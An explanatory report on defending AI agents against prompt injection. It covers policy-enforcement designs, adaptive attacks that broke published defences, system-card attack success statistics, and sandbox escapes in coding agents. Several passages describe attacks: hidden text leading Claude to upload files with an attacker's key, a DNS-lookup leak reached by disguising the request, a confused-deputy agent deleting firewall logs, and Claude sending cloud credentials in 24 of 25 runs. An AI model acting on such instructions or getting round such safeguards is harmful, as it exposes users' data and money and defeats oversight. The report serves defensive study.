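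Conseca, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, has a model write a policy for each task, which an ordinary program then enforces. The model sees the user's request and other context that the developer trusts, but no untrusted content. This protects the policy from planted instructions, though the model can still misjudge what the task requires. For the studio, the model could reasonably allow one payment to the printer, but it could not specify the amount, which is in an email that it must not read.

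### Rules about where a value comes from

Some recent proposals avoid predicting the right value and specify who may supply it. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, begin by marking the parameters through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. They do this once for each set of tools. For each task, a model then reads the user's request, without any emails or web pages, and chooses a rule for each of those parameters. The main rules accept values from one or more of these sources:

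- the user's request and identity;
- a source that the request names and the platform can authenticate, such as signed email from a particular sender;
- the user's own protected records, such as a log of completed orders.

Write $A(m)$ for the kinds of source that rule $m$ accepts, and $C_t(a)$ for the texts from source $a$ available by step $t$ of the task. The rule then admits the values

$$\mathrm{Adm}_t(m) = \{v : v \text{ occurs whole in some } c \in C_t(a) \text{ with } a \in A(m)\}.$$

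An ordinary program blocks any call in which a marked parameter has a value outside that parameter's allowed set. The rules stay fixed during the task, but the sets grow as the agent reads, so the agent can use an amount that nobody knew at the start.

Suppose the studio's rules accept the printer's authenticated email as a source for both the account number and the amount. The real invoice then supplies the real account number and £1,840. The attacker only posed as the printer, so the new account number and the £8,140 appear in no accepted text, and ROPE blocks them however persuasive the message is. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES could not distinguish the two amounts.

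The defence fails if the attacker has broken into the printer's mail account, because the false invoice then carries a genuine signature. It also checks only where a value came from, so if the printer's email mentions an old bill of £2,400, an instruction planted elsewhere might lead the agent to pay that amount instead. In one of Ma and colleagues' own tests, an agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with ROPE, against 46.7% with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model.

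*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses add-ons whose descriptions an attacker may have written. Its hypothetical example is a mail add-on whose code always sends a message and whose written instructions tell the model how to compose it. The instructions give a fixed template in the harmless version and tell the model to copy a credential into the message in the malicious one. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who checks only the code before installation cannot tell them apart.

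PACE decides whether to allow each call immediately before it runs, when the actual arguments exist. It derives the agent's authority from the user's authenticated request alone, and limits that authority by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry time. It also records paths by which untrusted text or protected data could have reached the call, and can block the call to cut those paths. However, Li and colleagues' strongest guarantee applies to a version that preserves those cuts and rechecks the final call. All their experiments use a different version, which can restore some blocked calls and repair others without a final recheck. The results therefore give little idea of how useful the version with the strongest guarantee would be.

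### Whose authority the agent uses

In the simplest arrangement, an agent logs in as its user and has all the user's rights. The studio's assistant could then open the owner's tax records while paying a printer, and the bank's logs would record the fraudulent payment as the owner's.

OpenAI recommends giving agents identities separate from staff accounts. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys. They also want a registry of approved agents, with access denied to any agent not on it. With separate identities, a company can suspend an agent without locking out the employee it works for, and can tell from the logs which of them acted.

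An agent with its own permissions can become a "confused deputy", using them to do things for a user that the user isn't allowed to do. In a scenario from the agencies' guidance, a company lets an update agent write anywhere on its devices to install patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't allowed to. To prevent this, the system has to check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

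Limits on an agent also have to take into account the task it was given. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Company rules may allow the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract, so OpenAI would have it stop and ask for approval.

### What official bodies advise

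In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC post that calls models confusable deputies, David C also endorses a rule based on who wrote the content. The rule, which comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger who emails the studio has no right to pay anyone from its bank account, so an assistant reading the stranger's email should not have that right either.

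The post recommends safeguards that constrain actions without relying on a language model. David C also wants developers to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failures may give an early warning. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword a message endlessly. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which led to a decade of breaches before developers adopted better defaults.

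The six-agency guidance, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, is stricter about where organisations should use agents. The other five agencies are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. All six tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

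One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the studio's problem on a larger scale. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies recommend checking permissions at each call, forbidding agents to change their own privileges, and expanding access gradually as evaluations justify it.

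If taken literally, the limit to low-risk tasks would probably stop a company from using an agent to pay invoices. But the agencies are inconsistent, since they also recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which only makes sense if organisations use agents for such actions.

### When a task needs all three powers

One objection to these limits is that people want agents because they can read private data, understand outside material and act on both. McKerchar calls the resulting exposure "the architectural cost of usefulness", and says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained. Meta concedes that its rule will not fit some sought-after uses, such as background work where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Developers are also giving agents more autonomy. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*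 that Anthropic has made auto mode, which interrupts users less often, the default in Claude Code on several paid plans.

Defenders of limits reply that an agent seldom needs unrestricted use of all its powers. An agent that can pay only known suppliers, up to a cap, is much less dangerous than one that can pay anyone any amount. McKerchar wants companies to assume that attackers will sometimes control the model, and to contain the damage with isolated credentials, sealed tools and restrictions on outgoing traffic. Some of his other advice, such as monitoring endpoints and networks, favours the kind of products Sophos sells, but much of his list doesn't require them. For example, he would let an agent propose a new tool but require a person to approve it, so that one planted instruction could not permanently expand the agent's powers.

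Blocking an action also doesn't have to end the task. In APPA, each approval covers one exact call and expires with it, so an attacker cannot reuse it for another payment. The agent can also read a suspicious document in a temporary branch, which returns only a value in a fixed format and leaves the main context unchanged. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that this value can still be false, as it can with the workers in AGENTSYS.

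The studio could use one assistant that can only summarise the mail, and another that never reads the mail and can make a single payment of up to £2,000 to the printer's known account. The owner would then have to copy the amount from one to the other, which is part of the work the assistant was meant to take over. If the first assistant passed the amount along automatically, a planted invoice could influence the payment again, but the studio would overpay the printer by at most £160.

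## Do trained models and filters hold against attackers who adapt?

If the model almost never obeyed a planted message, the studio's owner would have little reason to split the assistant in two and copy amounts by hand. Some companies now publish attack success rates low enough to make such a model seem plausible. How meaningful those rates are depends on the attacker in the test, because a defence may stop every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against someone who studies the defence and keeps trying.

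### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious interest in making model defences look bad.

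Each attack ran as a loop that proposed a text, scored the defended system's response and revised the text. The researchers revised texts using calculations on the model's internals, a second model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, or people, more than 500 of whom joined an online competition. For each defence, they picked the method they expected to work best. They assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They also checked the successes by hand, since models that grade attacks can be fooled too.

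| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Above 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful output | 100% |
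| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data channel | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | A later version of SecAlign | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Three separate classifiers that scan for attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Another classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Asks a detector model to repeat a secret, and flags text that prevents it | Every case tested |
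| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Ten of the twelve defences are relevant to prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. The table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test, and these tests ranged from making a model print a fixed phrase to making an agent misuse its tools. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is the best of the classifiers.

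MELON relied partly on a hidden prompt and did worse once the attacker knew about it, which illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a design should not depend on attackers' ignorance. The classifiers failed because many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notes, and a classifier strict enough to flag them would also have flagged a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks, because they take few resources to add.

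The people in the competition beat every defence they faced with only limited feedback. The automated search had more help, because it received each classifier's verdict and confidence score after every try. Someone who emails the studio gets neither. Yet on a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the two, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. The people's score is collective, counting a success if at least one of several hundred people got through, and a typical participant would have done much worse.

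The original near-zero rates seem to result from weak testing, which is not limited to these twelve papers. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey used automated optimisation, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written attack templates.

This evidence doesn't show that every trained model will fail. Earlier research on image classifiers found that training on a prepared set of attacks gives little protection. Models gain real robustness when developers generate new attacks during training, but only against the kinds of attack generated. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are closer to the first method, and the continuous attack generation at OpenAI and Google is closer to the second, so the newer models need their own tests.

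### What the system cards report

Developers usually publish such tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Narisetty and colleagues cite rates for Claude Opus 4.5 that reach 63% after a hundred attempts. The same rates appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

Narisetty and colleagues place the Opus 4.5 figures in coding environments, apparently by mistake. The Decoder attributes them to the security firm Gray Swan, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card reports results for one, ten and a hundred attempts only on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers tool use. The card's coding results are far lower, at 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% after 200 with extended thinking (where the model reasons at length before it acts).

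The card has two charts for the Gray Swan benchmark, one for indirect injection alone and one that also includes direct injection and jailbreaks, which raised all the success rates. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart its 63% figure comes from, so the figure may overstate the danger from planted content.

Anthropic's engineers said their figures for Opus 4.7 came from the same benchmark. If the attacks and their mix were also the same, the success rate after a hundred attempts fell from 63% to 5–6% between the two models. According to the Opus 4.5 card, Gray Swan built the benchmark by collecting attacks that people had refined against leading models and keeping those that worked on several of them. So although the engineers call the attempts adaptive, the benchmark tests how well existing attacks transfer to a new model. Those are easier to withstand than an attacker who works on that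 model directly.

Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because Claude models had come close to the maximum score. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports these chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

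- 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5;
- 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best result outside Anthropic;
- 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the two other GPT-5.6 variants.

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through public services that may have included some, so this difference probably didn't favour Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark.

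Other companies disclose less. VentureBeat compared their documents in 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors (links to outside services), and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added results for GPT-5.6 in August. In those results, the model rarely failed when the attack came through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and external content, as it would for the studio. Most of the detailed evidence for falling rates therefore comes from one company's reports about its own models.

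### What repeated attempts add

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work everywhere, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The reported rates for Opus 4.5 fall short of this formula, and so do those for other models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Reported after repeated attempts | If independent |
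|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63.0% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | About 10% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

Uneven difficulty between scenarios would explain the gap. If scenario $i$ has its own chance $p_i$, the average over $N$ scenarios is

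$$P_k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k,$$

which can never exceed the figure for a uniform $p$ with the same average. Easy scenarios fall early, and further attempts on them add nothing. Suppose each attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 7.5% chance in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what The Decoder reports. Many other mixtures would fit about as well, so this doesn't establish how the scenarios really divide. Attempts may also resemble each other, in which case a model that resists one will tend to resist the next.

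In that example, a thousand attempts would break no more scenarios than a hundred would, because the remaining 37% never break. This holds only while the attacker uses the same set of attacks. A new kind of attack may break scenarios that had looked safe, and a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks cannot measure how often that happens.

### Tests with a stronger attacker

Gray Swan's Shade, an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight, comes closer to measuring how well defenses hold against attackers who adapt. In the Opus 5 card's coding test, Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% and 23 scenarios. Shade had already adapted to these scenarios by attacking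 earlier models, but it had not adapted to the weaknesses of Opus 5.

Anthropic argues that this test favors the attacker, because real attackers seldom know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Earlier results are a reason to be cautious about very low scores. In the computer-use test for Opus 4.5, where the model operates a graphical interface, Shade never succeeded against the model with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks. In the Opus 5 card's version of the test, Shade succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8, a later model. The newer model may have been weaker in some respects, or the attacker may have improved, and the published figures don't separate the two.

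Resistance also varies with the kind of work. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding but 29.7% in a browser test that used professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it). Opus 5's rate in the browser test was 3.70%. A low rate in coding could therefore badly mislead a company choosing a model to browse the web.

Filters can make a single attack less likely to succeed but do little against an attacker who keeps trying. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, Anthropic's computer-use safeguards cut the attack success rate for one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 92.9% with the safeguards and 85.7% without them, a difference that probably amounts to one scenario and could easily be chance.

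Later filters did better. Anthropic reports that in browser tests of Opus 4.5, the old safeguards reduced attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones reduced it to 1.4%. In the coding test for Opus 5, probes that scan tool results reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4. Auto mode, which combines such probes with a second model's check on each action, had the largest effect. In the browser test, it reduced attack success against Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero across 129 scenarios, with ten attempts each.

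The safeguards deserve much of the credit for that zero, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes to the model. Mythos 5 also scored zero in auto mode, even though almost a third of attempts succeeded against the model on its own. Anthropic does not state whether the red-teamers adapted their attacks to auto mode. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that doing so could make a large difference.

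All these rates also cover only hostile text that arrives through a tool. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The rates don't cover false information either, such as the studio's changed bank details.

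### No successes in 720 runs

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test, which it describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran the test in July 2026, using 72 indirect injection scenarios that it wrote and withheld from Anthropic. It ran each scenario ten times. Successful attacks would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

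None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded in Auto-review mode and 137 (19.03%) in Full Access mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change that mode's result.

A run of zeros does not prove that the true rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which 720 independent attempts would all fail one time in twenty:

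$$(1-p)^{720} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.42\%.$$

A model with that rate would have about a one-in-three chance of giving way at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

But the 720 attempts were not independent, because ten runs of one attack on one model tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the bound would rise to 4.1%. A model's behaviour varies a little from run to run, so a suitable figure lies somewhere between the original bound and 4.1%. Both calculations also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, which nobody can guarantee.

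More importantly, the testers optimised their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models they reported on, so every reported model faced attacks adapted to a different one. These attacks may have been a hard test for the newer Claude models if they share weaknesses with Opus 4.7, or an easy one, since Anthropic had had time to correct any weaknesses it had found in that model. The bounds of 0.42% and 4.1% don't apply to an attacker who works on Opus 5 in auto mode from the start.

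The test gives little information about auto mode, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with safeguards bypassed. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, leaving auto mode almost nothing to stop. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because 42 successes are too many to attribute to chance. However, it compares the models more than the finished products, since Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

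### Whether a low rate is low enough

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) responds to these figures by calling prompt injection impossible to prevent in the general case, but adds that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases." One of the blog's readers objected that the paper behind the first claim is about jailbreaks, and that models built differently might avoid the problem. The practical disagreement is about how much harm a small remaining rate of successful attacks allows, which doesn't depend on a proof.

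The optimistic view is that a falling attack success rate is enough for most uses. If the studio received five messages a year as effective as those in the IPI benchmark, Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would mean about a 1% chance of a successful attack that year. Most hostile email is cruder than that, and small firms already accept comparable risks from invoice fraud. Attackers may also give up on agents if tricking people is easier.

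The opposing reading is based on the attacker's total gain. Someone who sends the same message to 100,000 assistants can expect 200 successes at a rate of 0.2%, which would bring in £368,000 at £1,840 each. The expected number is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. If they aren't, the outcome may be more extreme, because one of the universal attacks that Shi and colleagues worry about could fool most of the assistants at once. An average over many attacks hides such rare cases. Even one success may be unacceptable for a target with something very valuable to lose.

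This disagreement could be narrowed by a test in which skilled people, rewarded for success, attack a current model and its safeguards with full knowledge of both, while the organisers increase the number of attempts tenfold at a time. If the share of broken scenarios levelled off even as the attackers changed methods, that would strongly support the hopeful reading. If it kept climbing, low single-attempt rates would mainly measure how long an attacker has to persist. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported on live contests in which participants attacked its latest model for rewards, but it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

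Tests cannot measure how often real attackers try, or how soon anyone notices them. To find out, companies would have to publish how many of their agents' tasks involved hostile text, how many of those attacks succeeded, and how many failed attempts came before each success. Without these counts, a low number of reported thefts could mean that attacks fail, few people are trying, or victims haven't noticed.

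## Do sandboxes hold, and what leaves through the permitted openings?

A working sandbox limits an agent even after the model has obeyed an attacker, so its protection doesn't depend on a low attack success rate. But since mid-2025, researchers have reported dozens of ways past the boundaries around coding and office agents. In the best-documented cases, they used something the boundary allowed, such as an approved website or a file that a program outside the sandbox would later run. None of those cases involved breaking a kernel or a hypervisor.

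### Settings that took effect too early

Claude Code can read settings from a file in the project folder, so that everyone on the project shares them. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore change the settings. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), by researchers at the security company Check Point, describes three ways hostile settings could take effect without the developer's informed consent.

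- A hook, here a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its work, ran as soon as the developer accepted the folder. The trust question had mentioned running files "with your permission", which suggested that Claude Code would ask again first.
- The settings could approve MCP servers in advance. The commands that start those servers then ran while the trust question was still on the screen.
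- The settings could redirect Claude Code's requests from Anthropic's servers to an attacker's. Claude Code sent requests before the developer had answered, and each one contained the developer's API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. With that key, an attacker could read and delete files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic.

Ordinary program code read the settings and acted on them, so the attacks did not need to deceive the model, and better training would not have helped. Claude Code's sandbox would not have helped either, because hooks and local MCP servers run outside it.

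Check Point reported the flaws between July and October 2025, and Anthropic took 36, 19 and 61 days to fix them. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists no known exploitation of the MCP flaw. Anthropic's engineers say each fix makes Claude Code wait until the developer has accepted the folder before reading or running project settings.

The engineers describe a hook that ran before the trust question appeared, but Donenfeld and Vanunu's hook ran after the developer said yes. They report that Anthropic fixed it with a clearer warning. Delaying hooks until after the trust question doesn't protect a developer who accepts a hostile folder, so that developer still depends on reading the warning and taking it seriously.

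OpenAI made a similar mistake with Codex CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the tool ran commands from a project's settings at startup without asking the user. Anthropic's engineers advise developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings with the same caution as a request from the internet.

### An approved destination

Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to almost every website, but it had to allow Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, describes how an attacker could use this exception. A user connected a folder of confidential property files and added a document from elsewhere. Hidden text in the document contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude used that key to upload a loan estimate to the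 attacker's Anthropic account, and nobody had to approve the upload.

The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5 to send customer records out by the same route. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in claude.ai, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Cowork made the weakness more serious because it could read files on the user's computer. Anthropic had told users to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison thought unfair to ask of people who don't program.

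The engineers now treat approving a domain as permitting every function available there. To fix the leak, they put a proxy inside the virtual machine. It forwards requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. But a program that took over the guest kernel could presumably tamper with the proxy, which makes the proxy a weaker barrier than one outside the machine.

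The same problem arises at any approved site where strangers can open accounts, such as a file-storage service or a code host. Anthropic could check for its own token because it runs both the product and the service. For other sites, someone has to build an equivalent check, and the proxy has to be able to read the request. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the requested hostname and does not inspect encrypted traffic. It therefore cannot identify which account on an approved site will receive a file.

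Even the hostname check has failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports two bugs in Claude Code's network sandbox:

- The software treated a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic as permission to allow everything. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025.
- The filter and the operating system read a specially formed hostname differently, so the filter approved one site and the computer connected to another. This bug lasted from the sandbox's general release in October 2025 until the end of March 2026.

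Aonan Guan, who reported the second bug, complains that Anthropic did not warn Claude Code's users about either bug. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the second bug before receiving his report. That reply addresses who found the bug first, but not the lack of warning. Without a warning, a team affected by the first bug had no way of knowing that its sandbox was effectively off.

### An approved command

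Claude Code runs some commands without asking the user because they look harmless, and in 2025 these included several that look up a website's network address. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how text planted in a source file got the agent to leak a secret through one of them. To find an address, a computer sends the website's name to a name server, which can forward the query to a server that the domain's owner controls. If the name contains a secret, the owner receives it, even though the agent never opens a web page.

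At first, Claude refused direct requests for the secret and refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use. It complied once the researcher disguised the request and chose an ordinary domain. The researcher had found the weak commands by giving Claude the list and asking it for a way around the approval rule. Anthropic fixed the flaw 11 days after the report. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), the public advisory, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

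This leak predates Claude Code's sandbox. A command with no direct network connection should be unable to send such a query, provided the proxy rejects unapproved names before looking them up.

Codex CLI had a related flaw. It allowed a git command that normally only displays information, but did not check its arguments, some of which make the command change things. Techzine reports that OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security, who found the flaw, argue in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that a rule must consider the exact command, its arguments, the folder, the settings in force and the possible side effects. These are hard to predict for a program as flexible as git, which is a good reason to restrict what any command can reach instead of relying on a list of safe commands.

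Such flaws are common. Slides from Black Hat (2026), a security conference, list four command-injection flaws each in Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro, three in Cursor, two in Gemini CLI and one in Codex. These counts aren't a fair ranking of the products because they depend partly on how hard the researchers looked at each. Only two of the fourteen flaws had a number in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so having few CVE numbers is poor evidence that a product is safe.

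### Files that other programs trust

A coding agent must be able to write to the project folder, and programs outside the sandbox often run or act on the files there. Many Python projects, for example, store their own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The agent in the code editor Cursor could alter that copy. One of the editor's extensions, which ran outside the sandbox, later started the interpreter while checking which versions of Python were available, so the altered file ran without the sandbox's limits.

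This is one of seven findings that Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026. In nearly all of them, the agent stayed within its own limits, and a trusted program outside those limits carried out the remaining steps.

| What crossed the boundary | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| A Python interpreter in the project folder | Cursor | Fixed |
| Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name | Cursor | Fixed |
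| Hook settings in the project folder | Cursor | Fixed |
| A task file that the editor runs | Antigravity (Google) | Lowered severity |
| macOS features that a blocklist had missed | Antigravity (Google) | Lowered severity |
| A git command that looked read-only | Codex CLI | Fixed, with a bounty |
| Requests to Docker's background service | Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Disputed |

The background service in the last row starts containers and can give them wide access to the host, so a sandboxed agent that can send it requests may get it to do things the agent cannot do itself. Cohen and colleagues list this flaw as fixed. Vaughan (2026), in a commentary also called *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Cursor patched it, OpenAI classed it as informational, and Gemini CLI's developers called it intended behaviour. If he is right, some users still have to block access to the service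 themselves.

The macOS finding concerns Google's configuration of Seatbelt, the same framework that Claude Code uses. Antigravity's profile allowed everything except what Google had listed as dangerous. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, calls such a profile "more of a suggestion rather than a restriction". An operating system has so many features that a blocklist will probably miss some dangerous ones. A profile that denies everything by default fails more safely, because a forgotten entry only blocks something useful.

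Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but rated them less severe because an attacker must first trick the developer or get them to trust a hostile repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw. These attacks do require several things to go wrong, but developers often open strangers' repositories, and a hostile install script could write many of the same files without manipulating the model.

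Ari Marzouk had found the same weakness on a larger scale in 2025. Over six months he collected more than 30 flaws, which he named IDEsaster, in AI code editors and related tools. Every AI editor he tested was vulnerable. According to The Hacker News, the attacks combine an injection, actions the agent may take without asking, and an ordinary feature of the editor.

In one group of attacks, the agent reads a secret and writes a data file that refers to a format description on the attacker's server. The editor automatically requests the description, and the request includes the secret. The agent never opens a connection, so a network limit that covers only the agent would not stop the leak. In another group, the agent changes the editor's settings so that the editor runs a hostile program. Many products made this easier by letting agents write in the project folder without approval.

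Marzouk blames developers for leaving the editor out of their threat models. They treated its features as safe because they had existed for years, but until recently only people had used them. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber also report recurring weaknesses across five coding tools from several vendors in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*. Pillar has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that monitors how other programs use an agent's files, but the vendors' own patches confirm most of its findings. Those findings came seven months after The Hacker News reported Marzouk's, so fixing flaws one at a time evidently did not eliminate this kind of attack.

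One defence is to stop the agent from changing a list of files that other programs will run, as Claude Code does with git hooks and its own settings. The list may miss some files if its writers don't know the editor and its extensions well enough. Cohen and colleagues prefer to run the programs that use these files under the same limits as the agent wherever possible. A developer can come close to this by putting the editor, its extensions and any Docker service in one virtual machine with the agent. A planted file would then run inside the virtual machine too, but it could run elsewhere if someone copied the project out.

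### When the user delivers the attack

All of these defences try to limit what a stranger's text or code can do. But in Anthropic's internal exercise of February 2026, the attacker's instructions came from the user. A researcher had emailed an employee a prompt, as if a colleague were asking for help, and most of it described routine setup work. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

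Claude refused in only one of the 25 runs and could not be relied on to do so. All the runs used the same prompt, so they don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic's engineers explain that training and classifiers are meant to catch departures from what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for the theft. They think a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

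Separating untrusted text from decisions would not have helped much either, because designs such as FIDES trust the user's request. Asking the employee to approve the transfer might have prompted a second look, but the attacker had already persuaded them to run the whole prompt.

The remaining option is to set limits that apply whatever the user asks for. If the agent cannot read the credentials folder, it cannot send the credentials anywhere, and if network rules block unknown addresses, it cannot send them to the attacker's server. Claude Code's default settings guarantee neither limit, so an administrator would have to block access to the credential files and stop users from adding domains. The file rule is more dependable, because the Cowork case shows that an attacker may be able to get data out through a domain already on the allowed list.

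The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. The team posted it in Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic's engineers defend isolation by saying that the hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filter were dependable across their products, and that the Cowork files got out through an allowlist proxy they had built themselves. Well-resourced attackers have tested the standard components for years, but few people outside the company had examined the proxy.

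The other cases support this distinction. Check Point's attacks relied on the order in which Claude Code loaded its settings, and Pillar's relied mostly on a mistaken idea of which files were harmless. A company can fix these mistakes without inventing a new kind of sandbox.

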